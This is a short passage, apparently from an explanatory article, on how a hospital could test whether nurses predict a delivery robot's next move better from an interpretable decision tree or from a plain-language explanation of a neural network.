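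The hospital could give some nurses the tree and others a plain-language explanation of the network, and ask both groups where the robot will go next. For a long delivery, Gyevnar and Towers suggest also asking about sub-goals, such as which ward the robot is trying to reach first. If both groups predict equally well, the hospital has little reason to accept the tree's extra failed deliveries for the nurses' sake. An engineer trying to find out why one delivery failed may still need the tree, and the hospital would have to test that separately.
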